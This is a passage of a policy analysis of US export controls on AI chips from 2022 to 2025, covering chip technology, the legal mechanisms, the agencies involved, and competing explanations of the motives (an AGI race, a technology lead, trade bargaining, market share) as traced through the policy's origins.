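# US export controls on AI chips, 2022–2025: a race for AGI or a trade bargain?

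## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get government permission before selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Biden administration introduced these controls, tightened them in 2023 and 2024, and published a version covering most of the world in January 2025. The second Trump administration blocked one more chip in April 2025 and dropped the worldwide version in May. That summer it allowed sales of the blocked chip to China again, and in December 2025 it agreed to sales of a much more powerful one. People who follow the policy disagree about whether its motive was a belief that very powerful AI was close or more ordinary aims of military advantage, trade bargaining and sales. Much of the evidence is in technical and legal details, such as where a chip comes from and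 who in Washington had a say in its licence.

### Why AI takes so many chips

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer feeds it text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor is flexible but does relatively few calculations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw images, does thousands at once, which is why GPUs became the standard AI chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute.

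The January 2025 rule controlled some finished models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022 and 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A single H100 would need about 10^11 seconds, or 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them would need about four months if they never had to wait for data.

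In practice, AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and each must also fetch numbers from memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, says that conventional memory delivers about 25 gigabytes a second. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory layers beside or above the processor, delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times as much. A regulator who wants to limit AI training can therefore target the speed of the chip, its memory, or the links between chips.

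Running a finished model takes far less compute per request than training it, but each word of an answer requires another pass through the model's weights. Serving millions of users also takes thousands of chips.

Chips matter to governments partly because extra compute improves AI models. Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In a simple form, the prediction error L falls with training compute C as L = a × C^(−b), where researchers estimate the constants a and b from experiments. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, cited an estimate that the compute for a model's final training run was doubling about every ten months. They doubted that this trend would keep increasing Washington's leverage, because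 the cost gave researchers a strong reason to look for methods that needed less compute. Scaling laws for prediction error also don't establish what a model with a lower error will be able to do.

That last gap matters because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, so two people who both expect AGI soon may expect different things. US regulations have recently added to the confusion. A footnote in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, so the new phrase in a chip rule doesn't show that its drafters had AGI in mind.

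### Who makes the chips

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips at issue but don't manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the manufacturing. The designers depend on specialised software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA. High-bandwidth memory comes from three producers. According to CSIS, SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 per cent of the market in 2023, Samsung had 38 per cent and the American company Micron had 9 per cent.

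Chip factories depend on machines that very few firms can build. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, competes with two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, in equipment for other steps, such as laying down thin films and etching them away. A third American firm, KLA, makes instruments that find defects. Rasser and Wolf wrote that Dutch, Japanese and American companies together supplied 90 per cent of the world's machines for making advanced chips, and that China depended entirely on foreign sources for them.

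The United States is strong in chip design, software and chipmaking machinery, but factories in Asia make the chips. A law that only blocked shipments from American ports would therefore miss most of them.

### The legal tools

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the president. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 now governs dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the law back to a Cold War act of 1949, which allowed controls to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. Later acts had expiry dates, and Congress repeatedly let them lapse, so presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for nearly all of the period from 1994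 to 2018. The 2018 act does not expire, and it leaves the choice of goods and technical limits largely to the executive. An administration can therefore tighten or undo chip controls without a vote in Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical products such as components and equipment. The description has to use properties that engineers can measure, so companies can design chips that fall just outside it. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that companies had lowered the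 performance of some chips just enough to need no licence.

If the chip and its destination together require an export licence, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping. BIS then reviews the application under its licensing policy for that destination. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the licence by default. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it by default, though officials told GAO that an applicant with enough evidence could overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can open or close a market by changing only this policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

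BIS also has quicker and narrower tools. It can tell a company directly that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with makers of chip design software in May 2025. It can also create licence exceptions, or name a trusted foreign customer as a "validated end user", which may receive certain goods under one standing authorisation. However, BIS may not charge for its approval. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites a statutory ban on fees for export licences and the constitutional clause that forbids taxes on exports.

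Other controls apply to particular customers. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List, and for many of these organisations they also need one for goods that would otherwise require none. A listing does not necessarily cut off a company's supply. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed companies, the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Restructuring can also restore access. Huawei sold its Honor business in November 2020, and because BIS did not list Honor, the new company could buy American technology again.

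The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control exports of chips made in Asia. Suppose Nvidia designs a GPU in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a dealer in Singapore sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. The chip may never enter the United States, but the dealer still needs an American licence if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS had applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, and in October 2022 it applied one to advanced chips bound for anyone in China. Since every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, Rasser and Wolf concluded that every GPU of the controlled class now fell under American law, wherever it was made.

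A manufacturer that could do without American tools and technology would escape the rule, which gave foreign suppliers a reason to stop using them. The 2022 controls also did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting time on controlled chips in a data centre abroad. BIS used a separate power to require Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product changed hands.

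BIS can bring these controls into force quickly. It issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the public comment period ended. One reason it gave GAO was that advance notice would let buyers stockpile chips. That reason applies to any product buyers can stockpile, so the speed of the rules is poor evidence that officials thought AGI was near.

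### Who decides

Commerce alone drafted the 2022 and 2023 rules, according to GAO. The Office of Management and Budget, a White House office, then circulated the drafts to the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Departments do not vote on the rules themselves.

Fergusson and colleagues describe a more formal process for licences. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that doesn't respond is counted as having no objection to Commerce's decision. If departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. The commerce secretary picks its chair, who decides the case without a vote. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes by majority. It can then appeal to a board of the four department secretaries,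 which also votes by majority, and finally to the president. The departments have 90 days for the whole process, but the president has no deadline.

Commerce thus has the advantage in routine cases but can lose contested ones. Entity List decisions, however, go to a committee that Commerce chairs. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so Defense can block a removal that Commerce wants. The Treasury sits on the committee in some cases but, according to GAO, has no vote.

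Commerce is in an awkward position in these disputes because it also exists to help American companies sell abroad. Until 1985, one agency within it both promoted and licensed exports. The Reagan administration separated the two functions but kept them in the same department. Commerce deals every day with the companies that lose sales to chip controls, and BIS consults an advisory committee with industry members on its rules. The Pentagon is mainly concerned with what a rival's armed forces could do with the chips, and it has no comparable duty to the sellers. The White House has to answer for both the commercial and the military effects, along with the rest of the relationship with China.

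Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that since at least 2016 BIS has been slow to list Chinese firms and close workarounds, despite White House concerns. One example is AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, which kept its status as a validated end user until December 2024. But Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, publicly threatened to control any chip that Nvidia redesigned to get around a limit and still be useful for AI. In November 2026, BIS seemed to distance itself from a new chip rule, announcing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy (BIS, 2026). The announcement does not explain this wording, which is odd for an agency describing its own regulation. Since the push for a control may have come from outside Commerce, the department's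 statements alone are not enough to establish the motive.

### The main steps, October 2022 to December 2025

The Congressional Research Service's timeline lists most of these steps. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* gives the exact day in December 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines for China |
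| January 2023 | BIS extends the controls to Macau |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and catches chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| April 2024 | BIS revises the October 2023 rules after public comments |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more machines and 140 Entity List entries |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the diffusion framework, a licensing system for most of the world |
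| March 2025 | BIS adds 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip in China |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the end of the diffusion framework (formal repeal: November 2026) |
| May 2025 | BIS requires licences for sales of chip design software to China |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts the software requirement after China agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets |
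| July–August 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume, with 15% of proceeds due to the government |
| September 2025 | BIS adds 23 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with a 25% government share |

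## Four explanations of the controls and what each predicts

The October 2022 rule is roughly what one would expect from a government that thought AGI was a few years off, but also from one that worried about Chinese missiles and had no opinion about AGI. Officials' statements only partly distinguish these motives, so it helps to work out beforehand how each would have led officials to behave.

### The explanations at their strongest

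The closing-window explanation is that officials restricted chips because they thought AGI might arrive within years and that a lead secured before then could be decisive. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argued that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors. He wrote that strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. He argued that if China couldn't get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. Anthropic has since written that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition. The company has a commercial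 interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers.

This explanation holds only if officials believed both that AGI was near and that being first would matter enormously. Someone can accept one and doubt the other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, the political scientist James Fearon argued that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and so could not safely invade it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, pointed out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true. Mueller's point matters more for explaining motive, because officials could have acted on mistaken beliefs about AGI.

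The technology-lead explanation does not depend on a forecast of AGI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in AI and other technologies that multiply a country's strength, according to CSIS. BIS justified its October rule by pointing to China's ability to produce advanced military systems, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The law article *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025) lists quantum computing and other weapons-related technology alongside AI as targets of the policy. Faster computers help an army whether or not they lead to AGI, and Washington has kept advanced technology from its adversaries since the Cold War. If the chip controls continue that practice, they can be explained without reference to AGI.

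In the bargaining explanation, the controls are an easy concession to deliver because the president can lift them without asking Congress, and China badly wants the chips. China has a similar asset in rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets. *The Coming Battle for AI* (Wordsworth, 2025) put China's share of rare earth mining at almost 70 per cent and of processing at more than 90 per cent. Each government can therefore hurt the other and offer relief. In the strongest version of this explanation, it hardly matters why anyone imposed the controls, because once they exist, an administration that cares more about trade than about AI can offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese concessions.

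The market-share explanation is about who supplies the world's AI developers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defining victory in the AI race as a world that runs on "the American technology stack" and not on China's. The stack is the chips plus the software and models that run on them. Switching is hard for developers who have written their software for one company's chips, so a Chinese lab that buys from Nvidia does less to help Huawei improve. Sacks has therefore argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. This explanation fits the loosening of 2025 much better than the tightening before it, because a government mainly interested in selling chips would be unlikely to start by banning sales of the best ones to a huge market.

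Sullivan disputes the commercial half of the argument. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a January 2026 interview, he recalled Nvidia complaining in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. He put its market value then at under $400 billion. After three years of controls, the company was worth several trillion dollars. Nvidia could evidently prosper without free access to China, but that doesn't show that the lost sales were small, and it doesn't address the argument about dependence.

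### Six tests

The table lists what officials would tend to do if each explanation were right.

| Test | Closing-window | Technology-lead | Bargaining | Market-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips targeted | Any chip useful for the largest AI models, whoever buys it | Chips with military uses, alongside other sensitive technology | Whatever China most wants, in pieces that are easy to release | Only the top tier, with the limit rising as Chinese chips improve |
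| Cost accepted | Very high | Moderate | Low, unless a deal will repay it | As low as possible |
| Offers to trade controls for unrelated concessions | Only under extreme pressure | Rare | Frequent | Rare, since sales are the aim |
| Substitutes closed off | All, starting with those that supply compute soonest | Chipmaking tools above all | As far as leverage requires | Chipmaking tools, but not rented American chips |
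| Enforcement spending | Emergency levels | Steady growth | Enough to make the control hurt | Low |
| Reaction to AI progress | Tighten as AGI looks closer | Adjust to preserve the gap | Little, since trade talks set the timing | Loosen as Chinese chips improve |

The choice of chips is a weak test of whether the controls are meant to stop China from reaching AGI first or to limit its weapons, because a ban on all Chinese buyers fits both explanations. Someone worried about AGI would fear a commercial lab in Hangzhou as much as a military one, so the limits should depend on how useful a chip is for large models, whoever buys it. Concern about weapons gives more reason to single out military buyers, but it can also justify a ban on all buyers, since the same chips have civilian and military uses and a chip sold to a civilian firm can end up with the armed forces.

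*Chips, China, and Choke Points* judges that the Biden administration appeared willing to accept some damage to domestic industry. That willingness counts against the market-share explanation but is only weak evidence about AGI. Only a much larger sacrifice, such as a lasting break with allies, would point specifically to a closing window. The comparison should also use the harm officials expected when they acted, which may differ a lot from the harm that followed.

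Offers to trade the controls are the clearest test of the bargaining explanation. An official who thought a lead in AI could be decisive would give up tariffs, or nearly anything else, before chip controls. But even that official might trade them if China withheld rare earths that American factories could not replace. Interpreting an offer therefore requires knowing who was under pressure at the time and how valuable the surrendered control was.

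When controls can substitute for each other, the order in which they are adopted matters. Controls on chips start to affect AI systems within a year or two, because a lab has to buy and install chips before it can train anything on them. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer because they work through factories. An official expecting AGI in three years would therefore go after smuggled chips and rented computing first, while one thinking about the military balance in 2040 could start with the tools. The market-share explanation also favours holding back tools. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* examines the industry layer by layer and concludes that only Nvidia and AMD gain from selling AI chips to China. Within the Western industry, only the toolmakers gain from selling tools, and those sales help China build a rival industry. Smuggling is less of a commercial worry, since Nvidia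 has still sold the chips that are smuggled.

Harithas's figures show why enforcement spending could indicate what policymakers believed. He estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have about 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, but argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single lab to match the American ones. The leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, roughly 2 per cent of the Chinese total. A leak of that size would barely change the national balance, but it could equip a frontier lab. Someone who believes in a closing window should therefore spend heavily to stop even modest leaks, while someone who wants a broad technological lead can tolerate them. However, Congress sets BIS's budget, so low spending may reflect lawmakers' priorities, and an administration's budget requests are better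 evidence of what it believed.

The last test, the reaction to AI progress, works badly with news about China because people interpret it in opposite ways. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones. Sullivan told The Verge that this reinforced the case for controls, since DeepSeek's chief executive had named chips as the main constraint. Others took the release as proof that controls don't work. Unexpectedly fast progress by American labs is a more useful test because it does not improve China's position. An official who only wants to preserve a gap therefore has little reason to respond to it, while one who believes in a closing window now has less time to act.

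### How much an observation shifts the odds

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how to use the tests. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the closing-window and bargaining explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. China then offers to buy more American soybeans in return for looser chip limits, and Washington refuses. Say a government that believed in a closing window would refuse such an offer 80 per cent of the time. A government that saw the controls as bargaining assets would refuse 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to hold out for more. The rule for updating is:

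odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation under closing-window ÷ chance of it under bargaining)

The odds are now 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 4, or 4 to 1 for the closing-window explanation over the bargaining one. If these were the only two explanations, the probability of closing-window would have risen from 50 to 80 per cent. If enforcement spending then stays flat, which has a 30 per cent chance under closing-window and a 60 per cent chance under bargaining, the odds halve to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

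BIS then announces that the controls protect national security. Almost any administration would give that reason, whatever its motive. If the chance of the announcement is 95 per cent under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The statement may be sincere and may matter a great deal in court, but it does not help to choose between the explanations. The same is true of anything else that all four predict.

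The soybean refusal does little to separate closing-window from technology-lead. An official who cared only about missiles would probably have refused too, say 75 per cent of the time, which makes the ratio between the two explanations 0.8 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07. Evidence can thus count strongly against the bargaining explanation for a particular step without helping to answer the question about AGI. Closing-window and technology-lead are the hardest pair to separate, and the best evidence is probably the order in which officials closed off substitutes and how they reacted to faster AI progress. If one tight budget explains both flat spending and a shortage of inspectors, those observations should count only once.

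### Does the timing of AGI decide chip policy?

All this assumes that beliefs about AGI lead to particular chip policies. The best-known attempt to spell out the connection is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. They discuss superintelligence, AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, which is a stronger notion than AGI. They ask whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

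If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the chip supply chain. If China is racing but AI levels off and copying is easy, controls bring less benefit. In extreme cases they could do harm, because the US would then be competing to spread its systems abroad.

Two of the other cases show that, in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, the ease of catching up matters at least as much as how far AI will go. They still think controls are valuable for slowing China down where AI levels off, copying is hard and China is racing. But they call chip controls "essentially useless" if China has built a workable alternative to American chips, even where superintelligence is achievable.

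M. MacCarthy replied in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, February 2026). He granted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent and had required chips that only the United States could supply, because a delay of a few years would then have let American firms get there first. But he wrote that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. Strict controls, he argued, would therefore shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones, so he thought Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a move in the right direction.

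The claim that progress had stalled was wrong, as the results of 2026 show. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in government, told ChinaTalk that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model had caused a "sea change" in Washington's AI policy. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government then required a licence to export Mythos or another Anthropic model, Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. In September, Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) introduced a discussion of escalating warnings about catastrophic risk.

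MacCarthy also made an argument that does not depend on a plateau. He pointed out that Chinese firms had built capable models under the controls, and that one of them, Zhipu, had done so entirely on Chinese chips. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, this is a claim that catching up is easy. The evidence is mixed. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese models as several months or more behind, and Chinese labs as short of compute, partly because of the controls and partly because they have less capital. Sullivan put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If the gap is only six months after four years of controls, they do not seem to have held China back much, though without them there might have been no gap at all.

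Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI. An American official could still fear that they would change their minds, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that they would if the United States achieved AGI first.

Officials can also support chip controls without expecting AGI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an argument that the controls are meant to deny rivals the economy-wide benefits of AI, which require a great deal of compute even if no model is ever superintelligent. Amodei wrote in 2026 that safety advocates had backed the controls partly to keep options open while AI's effects were still uncertain. Even a modest chance of AGI within five years might be enough reason to do that.

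Conversely, someone who expects AGI could favour selling chips. If Chinese labs depend on American hardware, Washington keeps the power to cut them off, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers they need to improve. But chips already delivered keep working after a cut-off, so a sale gives China compute now in exchange for American leverage later. That is a poor trade if AGI is two years away, but a better one if it is fifteen. Sullivan adds that China's leaders had resolved to end their dependence on American chips long before the controls. If so, the leverage may never come. The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* gives a different argument for easing the controls. It favours an immediate international pause if superintelligence is close, and says that easing the controls would make one more likely.

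Very short timelines can also weaken the case for the controls. *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk discussion with the chip historian Chris Miller and the compute researcher Lennart Heim, argues that controls work through the long-term supply of chips. A developer could still find the 20,000 or so chips that a competitive model then needed, but would struggle later if training runs grew to millions. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* goes further, arguing that chip policy comes too late under short timelines and that under long ones the winner is whoever gets more benefit from AI. After readers objected, its author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter. The controls make most sense for someone who expects AGI to arrive late enough for a chip shortage to have an effect, but before China can build its own supply.

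### Whose motive?

US policy was made by two administrations, and many of the officials involved disagreed with each other. Sullivan told The Verge that the Biden administration's planning scenarios had assumed its successors would keep the export controls in place, and that this was perhaps "a failure of imagination". Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful and "effectively proven wrong", though Transformer reports that views within the administration were divided. *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* (Miller, 2025) describes a year of disputes between people who wanted tighter limits for security and people who wanted looser ones to protect chipmakers' market share.

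Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right, but a policy can be inconsistent either because nobody in government believes in the race or because those who do keep losing the argument. An official who wanted a rule because of AGI may have needed the support of colleagues who cared only about missiles, and a later president could give up the same rule in exchange for magnets. The four explanations therefore have to be compared separately for each change to the controls.

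## How the controls were prepared, 2019 to September 2022

The main legal tool for the Biden administration's chip controls came from the first Trump administration, which had developed it for a fight over phone networks. The idea of using it to hold back China's AI came mostly from a small group of researchers who joined the White House in 2021. Several of them have since said they expected AI to improve very fast, but it is harder to establish whether they also expected AGI soon.

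### Huawei, SMIC and ASML

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List to cut it off from American technology. The department added HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, that August, according to CSPC's *The Race for Semiconductor Supremacy* (2021). The listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had predicted, because suppliers argued that goods that never left American shores weren't American exports. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told the online magazine The Wire China that this was "a humbling experience" for the administration. The magazine interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls in 2025.

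In 2020 the department tried again, using the foreign direct product rule. TSMC, which made Huawei's chips in Taiwan, now needed an American licence to sell them. Chris McGuire, a civil servant who later worked on the Biden controls, described the episode in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said officials came up with this approach while looking for a way to stop Huawei's 5G base stations from spreading around the world. The Biden team kept the legal logic but used it to deny certain chips to a whole country, rather than all chips to one company as Trump's officials had tried to do.

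The first Trump administration also targeted Chinese chipmaking. In December 2020 it put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List, which CSPC attributes to the company's ties to the Chinese military and the Communist Party. The administration also pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. Wilse-Samson's *Chapter 4* dates that block to 2019. Sullivan, a critic of Trump's China policy, told The Wire China in March 2026 that the block "pioneered" the kind of choke-point restriction his own team then extended.

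Most Chinese buyers felt little of this. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a report from before the Biden team took office, found that the United States controlled specific chip technologies for all Chinese buyers but approved most of the licences. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.)

These early measures fit the technology-lead explanation well. They dealt with phone networks, a chipmaker with military ties and the machines for future factories, and people could support them without having a view about AGI. They don't explain why, two years later, the government stopped ordinary Chinese internet companies from buying Nvidia's best chips.

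### From think-tank reports to the White House

CSET supplied much of that argument. Jason Matheny ran the center at the time, and Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over the flow of chips and chipmaking machines to China. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan described what had convinced him. In 2020 Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which gave mathematical support to an intuition a few people already had about computing power. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that May, gave him more evidence that spending on compute made models more capable. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should focus on computing power instead of data.

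The change of emphasis mattered a great deal to export control officials. Nobody could stop China from collecting data on its own citizens, but the United States and a few allies controlled the supply chain for advanced chips.

The other source was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security and where McGuire led research. Its 750-page report of 2021 recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The commission also wanted to formalize the longstanding practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind the American one. It asked the president for an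 executive order on technology controls. One of the principles it proposed in NSCAI's *Chapter 14* (2021) was that controls would "not supplant investment and innovation".

The commissioners expected a great deal from AI, but they did not describe a race to AGI. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", and it borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". The race to the moon had a finish line and a winner, so someone who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive lead would probably have accepted the comparison.

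In 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire joined the Biden administration, some on the National Security Council staff and some in the White House science office. The Wire China reports that the incoming team already had instructions during the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking machines, and describes the controls on AI chips as a critical extension of that plan. Controls on machines take longer to affect AI than controls on chips, so starting with them is mild evidence for the technology-lead explanation. It is only mild because the administration issued both sets of controls on the same day, and a ban on chip sales would have achieved less if China could have bought the machines to make its own.

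Buchanan says that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied nearly everyone else. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who won over Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. So the push for the rule came from the White House, although GAO found that Commerce drafted the text. The work was slow. Buchanan remembers a colleague telling "Professor Buchanan" in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but that they were there to work on the practice.

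### Why the autumn of 2022

The first public hint of the controls came in July 2021, when Jake Sullivan told the NSCAI's summit that "quieter initiatives" on export controls would pick up pace in the coming months (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). By the end of that year, the plan to use the foreign direct product rule against China was firm enough to influence policy on Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border. Two people familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why, if they were planning to do this to China, they wouldn't do it to Russia. The United States applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022. By early 2022, Biden had signed off on the China controls, more than half a year before they appeared.

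The president had approved the policy months before the Taiwan crisis of August 2022, so the crisis didn't cause it. Officials also weren't reacting to the public excitement about AI that followed ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it in November 2022, a month after the controls.

Nvidia's production schedule did more to set the date. The company was about to begin full production of the H100, then its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get any and while China's own chipmaking was still limited. Japan and the Netherlands were in no hurry to restrict their toolmakers. The longer Washington waited for them, the more H100s would reach China, and those couldn't be recalled. But if Washington went first, American toolmakers would lose sales that foreign rivals could pick up. Rasser and Wolf raised this trade-off two months after the rule came out. Alan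 Estevez, who ran BIS, defended the choice as "a down payment" that showed the allies Washington would bear some of the cost.

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In the week after she left, almost two hundred Chinese military aircraft entered the island's air defence zone, more than a dozen warships sailed in and around the Taiwan Strait, and China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls and added urgency to steps already well under way, but denied that the controls were a direct response. In August the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100, an older flagship chip, or the H100 to China.

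The rush to beat a deadline doesn't support the closing-window explanation, because the deadline came from a factory. Stopping a sale is easier than undoing one, so even an official who expected AGI in 2060 or never would have had the same deadline. The choice of the H100 does show that officials cared about computing for AI in particular. The effect of the Taiwan crisis suggests a more familiar worry about war, since Chinese missiles falling around the island made one easier to imagine but had no bearing on how soon anyone would build AGI.

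In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said that before issuing the controls his team had considered Chinese retaliation, including a cut-off of rare earths, and had kept the controls narrow partly to avoid it. He also wanted the support of allies and American companies. The administration could have used the foreign direct product rule to block Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines too, but it chose to negotiate. Sullivan acknowledged that this let China obtain more of the machines than coercion would have. According to former officials, Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls but to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

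A government convinced that it had only a few years to secure a decisive lead would probably have accepted more risk. Buchanan wanted to accept more and says his view was "always maximalist", but he adds that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that a specialist in AI and chips did not.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

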